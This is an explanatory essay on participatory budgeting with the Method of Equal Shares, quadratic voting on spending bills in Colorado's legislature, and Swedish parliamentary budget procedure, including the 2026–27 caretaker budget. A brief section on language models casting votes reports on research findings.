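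Thiele's rule has another problem when costs differ. Peters and colleagues imagine a town with 60,000 people on the left side, 30,000 on the right side and a budget of $90,000. The left side wants three projects and the right side wants one. The town can afford either all three left-side projects or two of them and the right-side one. Thiele's rule chooses the second combination because its total is 120,000, against 110,000 for the first. That is proportional if every project costs $30,000. But if the left-side projects cost only $20,000 each, the left side's two thirds of the budget would pay for all three, and Thiele's rule still funds only two. Any rule that depends only on voters' utilities and on which combinations are affordable, including maximising the Nash product, must be disproportional in one of these cases.

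### What groups can count on

The main guarantee of Equal Shares is called extended justified representation. Suppose all the members of a group approve every project in a set T, and the group's share of the voters is at least as large as the share of the budget that T would cost. Then at least one member approves at least as many funded projects as T contains. In the first example, the four minority voters are 40% of the electorate and agree on two projects that cost 40% of the budget, so at least one of them approves at least two funded projects.

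The proof relies on the method always funding the cheapest option first. As long as every member of the group can pay an equal part, each unfunded project in T costs a member at most its price divided by the size of the group. Members therefore never pay more for other projects than they would have for those in T, so by the time the first member runs out of money, the method must have funded at least as many projects that member approves of as T contains.

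The guarantee covers only one member of the group because covering every member can be impossible, even in very small elections. It still implies that the group's average satisfaction is fairly high. If voters' benefits equal the costs of their approved projects, as in the version for cities, the guarantee applies to the money spent on those projects and may fall short by one project.

A stronger standard, the core, also protects groups whose members don't agree on everything. An outcome is in the core if no group of voters could use its share of the budget to buy a set of projects that every member prefers. The core resembles the proportional veto core, except that a group must be able to pay for its alternative.

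When voters have different utilities for different projects, the core can be empty. In an example from Peters and colleagues, six voters can afford three of six equally expensive projects. The first voter prefers project 1 to project 2, the second prefers 2 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 1, and none of them values any other project. The other three voters have the same cycle over projects 4 to 6. Only three projects can be funded, so one of these trios gets at most one of its projects. If the first trio gets only project 1, the second and third voters both prefer project 3. They are a third of the voters, and a third of the budget is enough to pay for it. The same happens whichever project the trio gets.

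Researchers didn't know for almost ten years whether the core could also be empty with approval ballots. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) still called the question open in May 2026. In September, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that it never is when all the options cost the same. They find an outcome along with payments from the voters that meet three conditions:

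- Every voter keeps at least as much money in reserve as they pay for any one project.
- No funded project receives more than its price.
- The supporters of an unfunded project have less than its price in reserve between them.

Suppose a group prefers some other set of projects, and we charge each member their existing payment for every funded project in that set and their whole reserve for every new one. Each member gains more approved projects than they lose, and a reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each is charged at least their full share of the budget. But no project collects more than its price, and the new ones collect less, so the set costs more than the group's combined share. Equal Shares lacks this protection because voters may have no reserve left. Peters and Skowron show that it still comes fairly close to the core, within a factor that grows only logarithmically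 with the number of seats.

*The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (2023) proved that when projects have different costs, the core can be empty if voters' satisfaction depends on the cost of the funded projects they approved, as cities using effective vote counts assume. It left open whether this can also happen when satisfaction depends only on the number of those projects.

Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, seems to settle that case as well. He proves that if each project's utility is between 0 and 1, there is always an affordable outcome in which no group can use its share of the budget to give every member at least 1 more unit of utility. With approval ballots, any gain is at least one whole project, so this outcome is in the core.

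### When the method needs a common scale

Approval ballots contain no numbers to rescale, so the method needs no common scale to count them.

This changes when voters state utilities. The method then picks the project with the lowest price per unit of utility and charges supporters in proportion to their stated utilities, so someone who gives a project 2 pays twice as much as someone who gives it 1. Suppose two neighbours share €2,000 and can fund either a bench or a fountain, which cost €1,200 each.

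| | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Price per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bench | 5 | 2 | €171 |
| Fountain | 2 | 4 | €200 |
| Bench, second neighbour's numbers doubled | 5 | 4 | €133 |
| Fountain, second neighbour's numbers doubled | 2 | 8 | €120 |

At first the bench wins, and the neighbours pay €857 and €343. When the second neighbour's utilities are doubled, the fountain wins, and they pay €240 and €960. The second neighbour's preferences haven't changed, but the method takes more of that neighbour's money for the fountain when the numbers are larger. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number doesn't change the result, but multiplying them by different numbers can.

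Doubling a voter's utilities doesn't affect the core, because each voter only compares two outcomes on their own scale. Skowron makes this point to justify restricting everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1. But the core doesn't settle the neighbours' choice either, because it contains both the bench and the fountain. Neither neighbour can afford anything alone, and they never agree to switch.

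Unlike the core, some guarantees that researchers use for stated utilities depend on how each member's numbers are scaled. Extended justified representation is one example, because it compares the members' utilities for each project and takes the lowest. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) develops stronger standards in which supporters share a project's cost in proportion to their utilities, so these also seem to need comparable numbers.

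The zero point also matters, since a utility of zero means that a voter doesn't care whether the city funds a project. Adding 1 to a voter's utility for every project is more than a rescaling, because it makes outcomes with many projects look better than outcomes with few.

### Wieliczka, Aarau and Świecie

Three towns used the method in 2023.

| | Wieliczka, Poland | Aarau, Switzerland | Świecie, Poland |
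| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | April | June | September |
| Budget | 1,000,000 zł | 50,000 francs | 1,070,000 zł |
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,800 | 2,553 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Projects funded | 30 | 17 | 17 |

Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares and has the most detailed comparison with the usual rule. According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), 18% of voters got none of the projects they voted for, compared with 28% under the usual rule. The average voter got 1.61 of the projects they voted for instead of 1.47. Equal Shares dropped four projects that the usual rule would have funded and used the money for eleven others. Some of these were in the south of the municipality, which would otherwise have had none. The method's inventors helped write this analysis, and it assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule.

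Aarau let each voter distribute ten points over at least three projects. Since every voter had the same number of points, the ballot fixed the exchange rate between voters, much as Leicht's fixed sums do for moral theories. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that every district got at least one project, whereas the usual rule would have funded only city-wide projects and projects in the central district.

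About 8% of Świecie's 32,800 residents cast valid votes. *Świecie 2023* doesn't compare the result with the usual rule. The town excluded any project whose share of the voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. This ruled out one project, which cost 48.2% of the budget and was supported by 14.7% of voters.

*Election Results*, the list on the method's website, is incomplete and in May 2026 still included only these three elections. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes an extended version of the method that the Swiss city of Winterthur used in 2025 to fund cultural projects. This version converts both individual votes and small groups' assessments of the proposals into virtual money.

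### Unspent money

Equal Shares often leaves much of the budget unspent, which is the most practical objection to it. If someone votes for a single project and it loses, that person's share of the money goes unspent. In simulations with ballots from Warsaw, the method spent 60% to 70% of the budget, according to *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares*. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) found that it spent an average of only 45% of the budget in real elections.

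The standard remedy is to give voters more virtual money than the city has. The city reruns the method with slightly larger shares until no further project fits in the budget or the next increase would select projects that cost more than the budget. In Wieliczka, this raised each voter's share from 151 to 313 zł. Voters then had about 2.06 million zł of virtual money in total, and the winning projects used less than half of it. Voters whose projects won therefore had much more influence than those whose money went unused, which weakens the claim that everyone has an equal say.

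Half of Wieliczka's voters had chosen only one project, and Świecie responded by requiring at least three. The Warsaw simulations suggest that the method spends more than 90% of the budget when everyone votes for at least eight projects. Cities can also save leftover money for the next year or spend it on something flexible, as Chicago did with street repairs.

Extra virtual money doesn't always help. Suppose 97 of 100 voters want a project that costs the whole budget of 100, and the other three want one that costs 3. The 97 voters' shares total only 97, so the method funds the small project, which leaves too little for the large one. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* calls this kind of result the Helenka paradox, after a case in which a small group's project left 97% of voters with nothing. It proposes letting supporters exceed their shares by a limited amount. That seems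 sensible to me, since no reasonable idea of proportionality requires giving up a project that nearly everyone wants for the sake of three people.

### Complexity and strategic votes

Equal Shares is harder to explain than counting votes, and Aarau held workshops to introduce it. However, voters' virtual payments provide a specific reason for each rejection. One losing project in Wieliczka cost 50,000 zł, but its supporters had only 49,998 zł left after paying for more popular projects. Winterthur gave voters receipts based on their payments.

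The payments also give people a reason not to vote for a project they expect to win anyway. Suppose ten voters share 100 equally and all want a park that costs 50. Eight of them also want a path for 40, and the other two want a bench for 14. If everyone votes honestly, the park costs each voter 5, the eight have exactly enough left for the path, and the other two have only 10 between them. But if one of those two leaves the park off their ballot, the other nine pay 5.56 each for it. The eight then have too little for the path, and the two have 14.44, enough for the bench. When the method selects projects by effective vote count, it funds the park and the bench.

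This works only if the voter can predict the result, and if too many people try it, the park loses. Peters and colleagues accept that, in the worst case, voters can gain by voting strategically, but they leave open how much this matters in practice.

### Language models as voters

People who don't have time to read 64 proposals might let a language model vote for them. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared models with human voters in a participatory budgeting experiment. The models gave more weight to costs, approved different numbers of projects, and cast less diverse votes. Giving them personas brought their preferences closer to people's on some topics but made them more self-interested than the human voters. Changing the randomness of their answers never produced votes that were both diverse and humanlike. The paper recommends keeping people involved in the decision. Its models are now old, so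 these results are weak evidence about current ones.

More recent papers use language models for other tasks. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) uses them to allocate a budget and infer people's preferences, and *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) uses them to design the voting rules.

*Generative AI voting* (2024) argues that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies. Equal Shares limits the damage in one way, because a bad ballot can misdirect only its own voter's money. Suppose a model votes on behalf of two of the four minority voters in the first example and wrongly copies the majority's ballot. The majority's projects then have eight supporters with a combined 80, so four get funded. The two remaining minority voters still have 20, which pays for one of their projects.

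The method offers less protection if one model votes on behalf of a large part of the city's residents. If its ballots all favour the same projects, Equal Shares treats those residents as a cohesive group and spends a proportional share of the budget on those projects, even if the residents don't want them.

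## Quadratic voting on spending bills in Colorado

Equal Shares gives residents equal amounts of virtual money to pay for projects. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting on spending bills. Each member also received the same amount of virtual money, but used it to buy votes, and each additional vote for the same bill cost more than the last.

A budget committee decides nearly all of Colorado's spending, which was about $30.5 billion in 2019. It sets aside a small sum for programmes that legislators propose in separate bills. This sum was about $40 million in both 2018 and 2019, according to The Colorado Sun. By the start of April 2019, more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for that money.

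Chris Hansen, a Democrat on the House committee that decides which of these bills get money, had tried an ordinary vote in 2018. Each House Democrat got 15 votes for the 15 bills they most wanted to fund. This produced what Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with about the same number of votes. Members couldn't show which of their 15 choices they wanted most. A friend then put Hansen in touch with Glen Weyl, a Microsoft economist who promotes quadratic voting.

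### What a vote costs

According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 members each had 100 credits to allocate among 107 bills in 2019. Casting n votes for a bill used n² credits, so the first vote used 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5, and the tenth 19.

Here are the best ballots for a member who values four bills equally and for one who values them in the ratio 9 to 3 to 3 to 1.

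| | Votes, equal values | Credits | Votes, one favourite | Credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bill 1 | 5 | 25 | 9 | 81 |
| Bill 2 | 5 | 25 | 3 | 9 |
| Bill 3 | 5 | 25 | 3 | 9 |
| Bill 4 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 16 | 100 |

The second ballot is best because it has the highest score, found by multiplying the votes for each bill by its value and adding up the results. The ballot in the table scores 100. Putting all the credits on the favourite would buy ten votes and score 90, while five votes for each bill would score 80. The tenth vote for the favourite isn't worth buying, because the member would have to give up all the votes for the other three bills.

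The price is the square of the number of votes because the member's best ballot then has votes in proportion to the values, apart from rounding. If every vote cost one credit, the member would do best to spend all 100 credits on the favourite. If n votes cost n³ credits, the best ballot would have votes in proportion to the square roots of the values, so the favourite would get only three times as many votes as the fourth bill.

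All this assumes that one more vote is equally likely to make a difference for any bill. Hansen's colleagues seem to have noticed when this wasn't true. Proposals to legalise sports betting and to end taxpayer refunds permanently were among the most important of the session, but they got relatively few votes. Hansen thought this was because members expected both to go ahead wherever they ranked. Members may therefore give a bill few votes because they are confident it will go ahead, even if they care about it.

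### When the most votes mean the highest total utility

The main theoretical argument for quadratic voting is about votes that people buy with real money. Suppose a group is deciding between two options, and winning instead of losing is worth u dollars to a voter. If one more vote has a probability p of changing the result, it is worth pu. A voter who already has v votes pays about 2v for a little more of a vote, so they stop buying when 2v = pu, which gives

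v = pu/2.

If p is the same for everyone, each side's votes are proportional to the total value its voters place on winning, and the side with the higher total wins. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) adds the condition that the payments are too small to make anyone feel noticeably poorer.

But p isn't quite the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, study voters who know their own values but not each other's, and whose values are drawn independently from the same known distribution. If most of the total value is on one side, a voter with an extreme value on the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. They prove that such voters become so rare as the group grows that the expected loss of total value shrinks towards zero.

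Colorado's vote met few of these conditions. It had 41 voters and 107 bills, and members voted with credits that they couldn't use for anything else. Of these differences, the credits matter most for comparing utilities between people. When voters pay with money, the money provides a common scale, but people who can easily spare a dollar have more influence. Using credits removes both the advantage of wealth and the common scale.

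### What equal credits put in its place

If a member values the bills at u₁ to uₘ, the best ballot gives bill j

vⱼ = 10uⱼ / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₘ²)

votes, again ignoring rounding. Doubling all the member's values doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the votes stay the same. Each value is the difference between funding a bill and not funding it, so adding a constant to the member's utilities for all outcomes changes nothing either. Quadratic voting with credits is therefore scale-invariant.

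In effect, the credits rescale each member's values so that their squares add up to 100. This is close to variance voting, the method that MacAskill and colleagues prefer for moral theories, except that variance voting measures each value from the average and quadratic voting measures it from zero. (If the group is choosing a single option, members can vote against options, and every pair of options is equally likely to tie, the two methods are the same.)

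Suppose two members are voting on a housing bill and a road bill. The first values them at 80 and 60, so casts 8 and 6 votes. The second values them at 0 and 1, so casts 0 and 10 votes. The road bill wins by 16 votes to 8. If the two members' numbers are on the same scale, this is the wrong result, since the housing bill has a total value of 80 and the road bill only 61. But if the second member's values are 0 and 100 on that scale, the road bill has a total value of 160 and should win. Equal budgets set an exchange rate between the members' values without measuring it, so the ballots are identical in both cases and can't be used to determine which is true.

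In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) also describe a version with "voice credits", which they say maximises welfare if people value votes in proportion to how much they value changing the outcome. Total welfare is highest only if that proportion is the same for everyone. When members get equal credits, the proportion depends on how much else on the ballot each member cares about. A member who cares strongly about twenty bills has to spread their credits over all of them, while a member who cares mildly about one can give it ten votes.

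Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* that the efficiency results for money carry over to fixed budgets when there are many voters, because each voter would spend very little anyway. I don't think this follows, because under their definition unspent credits are worth nothing, so even a voter who hardly cares about the result has no reason to save any.

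They also prove that, unlike the Borda count, quadratic voting is unaffected by clones and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Both results assume that voters leave their votes for the existing options unchanged. But a member who has spent all 100 credits can support a new bill only by taking votes away from another. If a fifth equally good bill appeared, the member in the table who values four bills equally could give each bill only four or five votes.

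### What legislators said about it

The Equal Pay for Equal Work Act, a bill to narrow the pay gap between men and women, came first with 60 votes, according to a Wired report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019). That is about one and a half votes per member. Hansen said the leading bills were clearly separated from the rest, which the 2018 vote had failed to achieve. No member spent all 100 credits on one bill, and many spread them thinly over a large number. Members gave some extra votes to the bills they wanted most but also supported other members' bills.

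Hansen told the Colorado Sun that Democrats would undoubtedly have funded many of the same bills under any procedure. He thought the process had improved because leaders now knew how strongly members felt. Members still lobbied each other, though perhaps less, and leaders still had a large say in the final list. For example, they funded a low-ranked overhaul of the sales tax system. Democrats eventually found money for more than 40 bills, partly by trimming the cost of lower priorities.

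The vote itself did not account for the bills' costs. A bill that needed $5 million competed for the same credits as one that needed $50,000, so ranking the bills by votes could not show how to get the most out of $40 million. Under Equal Shares, the supporters of an expensive project have to pay more for it.

The Senate's Democrats had considered quadratic voting in 2019 but worried about glitches in the new software, so they ranked their favourite bills instead. Rachel Zenzinger, who led the Senate's appropriations committee, said ranking was less cool but more straightforward. Nobody can tell from the two results which method worked better, because House members mostly chose bills that had started in the House and may not have known the Senate's bills well.

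### Use from 2020 to 2023

State agencies began using quadratic voting in 2020. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* (Erichsen and Prewitt, 2021) describes how working groups practised by voting on their favourite local sports teams, then heard arguments for each proposal before voting on their goals for the year. The Department of Higher Education used the method to set spending priorities. A task force of ten public and private agencies used it on 19 proposals about behavioural health and found strong support for creating a new state agency, which the governor endorsed. The governor's office didn't adopt some other results, which disappointed participants.

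Senate Democrats joined in 2021, when the two chambers had $50 million and more than 80 bills to consider. Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022, and Democrats in both chambers held another in 2023. This timeline comes from RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. RadicalxChange judged that the polls gave a clear signal every time, but it is not an independent source, because Weyl helped to start the foundation and it supplied the software.

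### Trading votes

Because the first votes for a bill take the fewest credits, members can gain by agreeing to vote for each other's bills. A commenter on Marginal Revolution gives an example with four members who each care about a different bill. If each member spends all 100 credits on their own bill, each bill gets 10 votes. If each instead spends 25 credits on each of the four bills, every bill gets five votes from each member, or 20 in total. Georgescu and colleagues consider such collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting.

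Delegates in the moral parliament reach a compromise through deals like this. But the Colorado poll was meant to find out what each member cared about, and after the deal all four ballots would look the same.

The secret ballots offered some protection, since members couldn't check whether their partners had kept a promise. Hansen valued the secrecy for a different reason: it let members vote for what they wanted without political pressure. The secrecy was also the reason the polls ended.

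### The ruling of January 2024

Kerry Donovan, a former state senator, blamed the poll for the failure of her 2022 bill to improve wildfire investigations, according to *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) by KUNC, a public radio station in Colorado. The public couldn't find out which of her colleagues had given the bill a low priority. That autumn, the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition warned legislators that the polls broke the state's open meetings law. KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) reports that Democrats held another secret poll on 140 bills in March 2023 and then published the totals, which they had withheld in earlier years. In July, the Public Trust Institute, a conservative group, and a Colorado resident sued.

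Judge David Goldberg ruled in their favour on 5 January 2024. Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) gives two grounds, neither of which concerns the formula. First, Colorado law requires a meeting to be open if two or more members of a state body discuss public business at it. Legislators had voted alone on their computers, and RadicalxChange had sent back the totals. Goldberg found that this was a "serial meeting", a chain of separate communications that replaces a meeting and avoids its rules. Second, the law forbids state bodies to adopt a position by secret ballot, and RadicalxChange had deleted the individual ballots.

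The legislature's lawyers replied that the poll was only a "data point", because every bill still needed public hearings and votes. Goldberg answered that the law covers both the decision and how legislators reach it. He called quadratic voting useful and lawful if legislators do it openly, and banned them only from using it "without full transparency".

Open ballots would also have let members check that their trading partners had kept their promises. Goldberg wrote that a legislator's ranking can reveal "trading relationships", and he saw this as another reason to make the ranking public.

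### The survey of April 2024

The ruling allowed Democrats to keep the credits and publish the ballots, but they switched to a different survey instead. In April 2024 they sent their members a Google form that asked them to pick a limited number of bills in each of three categories: tax credits, bills that needed less than $200,000, and bills that needed more. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey* (2024) reported that an estimated 320 bills were competing for $25 million. The survey was optional, but a majority of Democrats took part, and Democrats published every participant's choices by name.

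With a limited number of equal picks, members could again show which bills they supported but not how strongly. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reported a five-way tie for first place among the more expensive Senate bills, including bills on free menstrual products for students, limits on public defenders' workloads, and new rules for funeral home workers. Two of the more expensive House bills also tied for first. This resembles the problem that had led Hansen to quadratic voting, although a five-way tie for first is much less of a problem than a whole list without clear preferences.

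Senate President Steve Fenberg said the appropriations committees would treat the results as one piece of information among others. Bills near the top of earlier polls had usually passed more often than those near the bottom. One exception was an "In God We Trust" licence plate, which the legislature approved in 2023 although it had ranked at the bottom of the Democrats' priorities.

It is unclear whether Democrats have repeated the survey since 2024. By 2026 they had less money to divide. KUNC's *The six biggest themes of Colorado’s 2026 legislative session* (2026) reports that another budget deficit left little for new programmes.

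## How the Swedish parliament votes on a budget

Colorado's credits let legislators show how strongly they felt about each bill. Most parliaments decide on spending by ordinary majority votes, which have no stable result when parties are dividing money. Suppose three parties of equal size have 100 to share, and each wants as much as possible for its own voters. The division (50, 50, 0) loses to (0, 60, 40), because the second and third parties both get more. That division loses to (40, 0, 60), which loses to (50, 50, 0).

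Every other division also loses to some alternative. At least one party always gets something, and the other two can gain by taking that money and splitting it between them, so there is never a Condorcet winner.

A parliament has to stop voting at some point, so the order of the votes matters. If the parties vote on two of these three divisions and then put the winner against the third, the third wins as long as each party votes for whichever division gives it more. For example, (0, 60, 40) beats (50, 50, 0) and then loses to (40, 0, 60), which leaves the second party with nothing. If that party looks ahead, it will vote for (50, 50, 0) in the first round, although it prefers (0, 60, 40). Then (50, 50, 0) beats (40, 0, 60) in the final, and the second party gets 50.

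### From one total to 500 appropriations

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, has 349 members, and most Swedish governments have no majority in it. Each autumn the government presents a budget, and opposition parties respond with complete "shadow budgets" of their own. The Riksdag describes two stages:

1. The Finance Committee collects the other committees' opinions and puts forward one proposal. It covers the expenditure ceilings for the next three years, next year's total spending, the limits for 27 expenditure areas such as defence and migration, the tax changes and the expected revenue. Members decide on all of this at once.
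2. The committees divide each area's money among about 500 appropriations. A committee can give more to the police and less to the courts, but it can't exceed the limit for justice. Members then vote on each area.

For 2026 the Riksdag approved spending of SEK 1,542 billion and estimated revenue of SEK 1,375 billion, leaving a deficit of SEK 167 billion. According to the Riksdag's *Yes to the expenditure limits and revenues in the 2026 Budget Bill*, members also raised property tax on wind turbines, cut energy tax on electricity and abolished vehicle tax on certain trailers. Each rival budget is a package, so a member who wants to abolish the trailer tax but not raise the turbine tax has to weigh one against the other.

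If there are more than two budget proposals, members eliminate some in preliminary votes. The final vote is normally between the government's budget and the opposition budget with the most support. Schjøtt-Pedersen (2024), in *Budsjettprosedyrer og mindretallsregjeringer*, emphasises that one of the two budgets always wins and that members may abstain. The winner therefore needs only more votes than its rival, not a majority of the Riksdag.

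### What the reform was meant to stop

Sweden adopted this procedure in the 1990s, after a financial crisis. Before then, the Riksdag could decide on spending item by item without first fixing the total, and a different majority could form on each item. According to *Riksdagspartierna och finansmakten* (Wockelberg 2024), a government commission argued in 1993 that the Riksdag spent money to please special interests and could not take responsibility for the budget as a whole. The commission wanted binding limits early in the process.

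Voting on programmes separately can leave every party worse off. Suppose three parties vote on three programmes, each of which costs 30, and each party's voters pay 10 of that in taxes. Each programme is worth 12 to two of the parties and nothing to the third, which is a different party each time. Every programme passes by two votes to one, because its supporters gain 2 each. But each party's voters pay 30 in total for programmes worth 24 to them. If the parties had voted on all three programmes as one package, they would have rejected it unanimously. Showing this doesn't require comparing utilities between parties, since every party loses on its own scale.

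Economists call this a common-pool problem. Each group fights for money that everyone pays in, and ignores most of the cost. Setting limits first forces the parties to consider total spending. But in a 1987 paper cited by Schjøtt-Pedersen, the political scientists John Ferejohn and Keith Krehbiel found that this top-down procedure does not necessarily lead to smaller budgets.

The table gives two invented examples of this. Each party has a favourite amount of spending on defence and on schools. On a chart with these two amounts as the axes, a party likes a budget less the further it is from the party's favourite point.

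| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total if they vote on each item | Total if they vote on the total first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First case | 10 + 40 | 40 + 10 | 30 + 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Second case | 10 + 10 | 10 + 50 | 50 + 10 | 20 | 60 |

When the parties vote item by item, the middle of their preferred amounts wins on each item. In the first case, this gives 30 for defence and 30 for schools, a total of 60. If they vote on the total first, the middle of their preferred totals wins, which is 50 in the same case. In the second case, most parties want little for defence and most want little for schools, but two of the three want a large budget overall, so voting on the total first makes the budget three times as large as voting item by item.

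The evidence from Sweden is more favourable to the reform. Schjøtt-Pedersen cites 2007 research that credits the reform with greater fiscal discipline, and he reaches the same conclusion about a similar reform in Norway. However, the crisis that led to the Swedish reform also gave the parties a strong reason to save, so it is hard to tell how much of the discipline came from the procedure.

### A custom of abstaining

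Minority governments usually get their budgets passed because, by custom, each party votes for its own budget and abstains once that budget has lost. If every party does this, the budget backed by the largest group wins, even if that group is far short of a majority. Wockelberg calls the custom an informal institution, because no law requires it but parties that break it are accused of irresponsibility.

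A second custom protects the package itself. In 1996 the parties agreed informally not to propose tax changes in committee that would undo the revenue estimates behind the spending limits. The opposition broke with this agreement in 2013. After the Riksdag had approved the centre-right government's budget, the Social Democrats, the Left Party, the Greens and the Sweden Democrats, a hard-right party opposed to immigration, united to stop one of its tax cuts.

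The Speaker refused to allow a vote on the change because the law requires the Riksdag to set limits and revenue in "a single decision". Members overruled the Speaker, and the Constitution Committee concluded that they could reopen the package if the change improved the budget balance. Committee members from the government parties disagreed. According to a book that Wockelberg cites, leading Social Democrats also came to see the move as a mistake.

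### Three defeats

Swedish governments have lost the vote on the overall budget three times since the reform. The table uses the seats each party won at the previous election. The actual vote counts were slightly lower because of absences.

| Vote | For the government's budget | For the winning budget | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Social Democrats, Greens, Left Party (159) | Four centre-right parties (141), Sweden Democrats (49) | – |
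| 2018 | Social Democrats, Greens, Left Party (144) | Moderates, Christian Democrats (92), Sweden Democrats (62) | Centre Party, Liberals (51) |
| 2021 | Social Democrats, Greens, Left Party (144) | Moderates, Christian Democrats, Sweden Democrats (154) | Centre Party, Liberals (51) |

In 2014 the Sweden Democrats broke the custom of abstaining. After their own budget lost, they voted for the centre-right one in protest against the government's immigration policy. Their spokesman Oscar Sjöstedt argued that other parties respected custom only when it suited them, and gave the 2013 tax vote as an example.

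Prime Minister Stefan Löfven announced a snap election, but then reached a deal with the centre-right parties. Under this December Agreement, the opposition would abstain where necessary to let a minority government's budget pass. Löfven's government had to start 2015 with the opposition's budget, but revised it twice that year. The Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2018) reports that the agreement ended in October 2015, when the Christian Democrats left it.

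The parties had still not formed a government two months after the 2018 election, so a caretaker government presented a stripped-down budget. The Moderates and the Christian Democrats proposed an alternative. As Sveriges Radio's *Just nu* reported, the Sweden Democrats enabled it to win by supporting it in the last round, which again broke the custom. Ulla Andersson of the Left Party also objected that the law's drafters had assumed nobody would propose a rival to a caretaker budget.

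In 2021 the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats merged their budgets before the vote, which let all three vote for their own proposal without breaking the custom. The Left Party did break it, by voting for the government's budget after its own had lost. The government's budget still lost, because the Centre Party and the Liberals abstained as custom required. The Greens then left the government, and the newly appointed prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, resigned. She soon returned to lead a Social Democratic government, which had to work with the opposition's budget.

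A budget that passes may still be changed during the year. If many members abstained, those who didn't vote for the budget can outnumber those who did, and some of them can form a majority to change it. In February 2020, parties outside the government's budget agreement gave municipalities another SEK 2.5 billion, offset by other changes. In April 2021, such parties added SEK 4.3 billion for elderly care without offsetting it. Schjøtt-Pedersen cites a count of more than forty budget revisions between 2018 and 2022, although two a year were expected under the reform. Many of these were the government's own responses to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

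### The budget for 2027

The election of September 2026 gave the left-leaning opposition a narrow majority, but it couldn't agree on a government. The Moderate prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, stayed on as caretaker, and his government presented a caretaker budget on 12 November. As a rule, such a budget continues last year's appropriations, as Dagens PS's *Svensk forskning får 1,45 miljarder mindre än planerat 2027* explains. The government made exceptions, notably for defence. Omni's *Försvaret och Kriminalvården vinnare* lists planned increases that the government dropped, including SEK 2.9 billion for the police.

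The Centre Party then changed sides. On 30 November the Riksdag approved Kristersson for another term with 127 votes in favour and 158 against, because a candidate fails only if at least 175 members vote against. According to the Riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026), his coalition of Moderates, Christian Democrats, Centre Party and Liberals has 136 seats. The Social Democrats, the Left Party and the Greens have 151, and the Sweden Democrats have 62.

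All three blocs had proposed alternatives to the caretaker budget. The Social Democrats, the Left Party and the Greens had a joint one, the Sweden Democrats had their own, and the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals had written one before the Centre Party joined them. If the Sweden Democrats had followed custom and abstained in the final vote, the left-leaning budget would have beaten the centre-right one by 151 to 136.

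On 3 December the Sweden Democrats announced that they would vote for the caretaker budget once their own had lost. Henrik Vinge, the party's economic spokesman, said that the centre-right parties' budget wasn't serious and would cost much more than they claimed (Wallberg and Svahn, *SD nobbar borgerliga partiernas budget*). The announcement left the government parties little choice but to support the caretaker budget as well.

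The caretaker budget seems to be the Condorcet winner, although each bloc preferred its own proposal. It beats the left-leaning budget by 198 to 151 if the government parties and the Sweden Democrats both prefer it. It beats the centre-right budget by 213 to 136 if the left-leaning parties would rather keep last year's appropriations than accept the centre-right additions. Under the custom of abstaining, parliament would have passed a budget that 198 of its 349 members liked less than the caretaker one.

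The next day the Moderates, the Christian Democrats, the Liberals and the Sweden Democrats agreed to pass the caretaker budget with SEK 3 billion in additions. According to Omni's *M, KD, L och SD överens om att rösta igenom budgeten*, SEK 2 billion of this will help households with their electricity costs. These four parties have 173 seats, enough to defeat the left-leaning budget even if the Centre Party abstains. The vote is due on 9 December.

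### What happens if nothing passes

Norway introduced a similar top-down procedure in the 1990s, but members of its parliament, the Storting, may not abstain. They vote on the proposals one at a time, normally starting with those from the smallest parties. A budget needs a majority of all members. Any member can also object to a final vote between the last two budgets, on the grounds that nobody should have to vote for a proposal they oppose. All the budgets can therefore fail.

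Norwegian governments have not lost a budget vote since the reform, although they have had to change their proposals to find a majority. Schjøtt-Pedersen argues that the risk of having no budget gives disproportionate influence to whichever party the government needs. With the Swedish seats of 2026, the left-leaning parties could have won under Swedish rules with 151 votes if the Sweden Democrats had stayed out of the final vote. Under the Norwegian rules, both the left-leaning parties and the government would have needed the Sweden Democrats to vote for their respective budgets.

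Some Norwegian scholars think the Storting could hold a final vote between two budgets despite objections, because the state needs a budget. Schjøtt-Pedersen suggests such a vote as a last resort, with all members required to take part.

As another safeguard, the Swedish constitution automatically continues the previous year's appropriation if the Riksdag hasn't approved a new one by 1 January. In the United States, many government agencies lose their authority to spend if Congress and the president don't agree on new funding in time. They then have to stop all but essential work, as they did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

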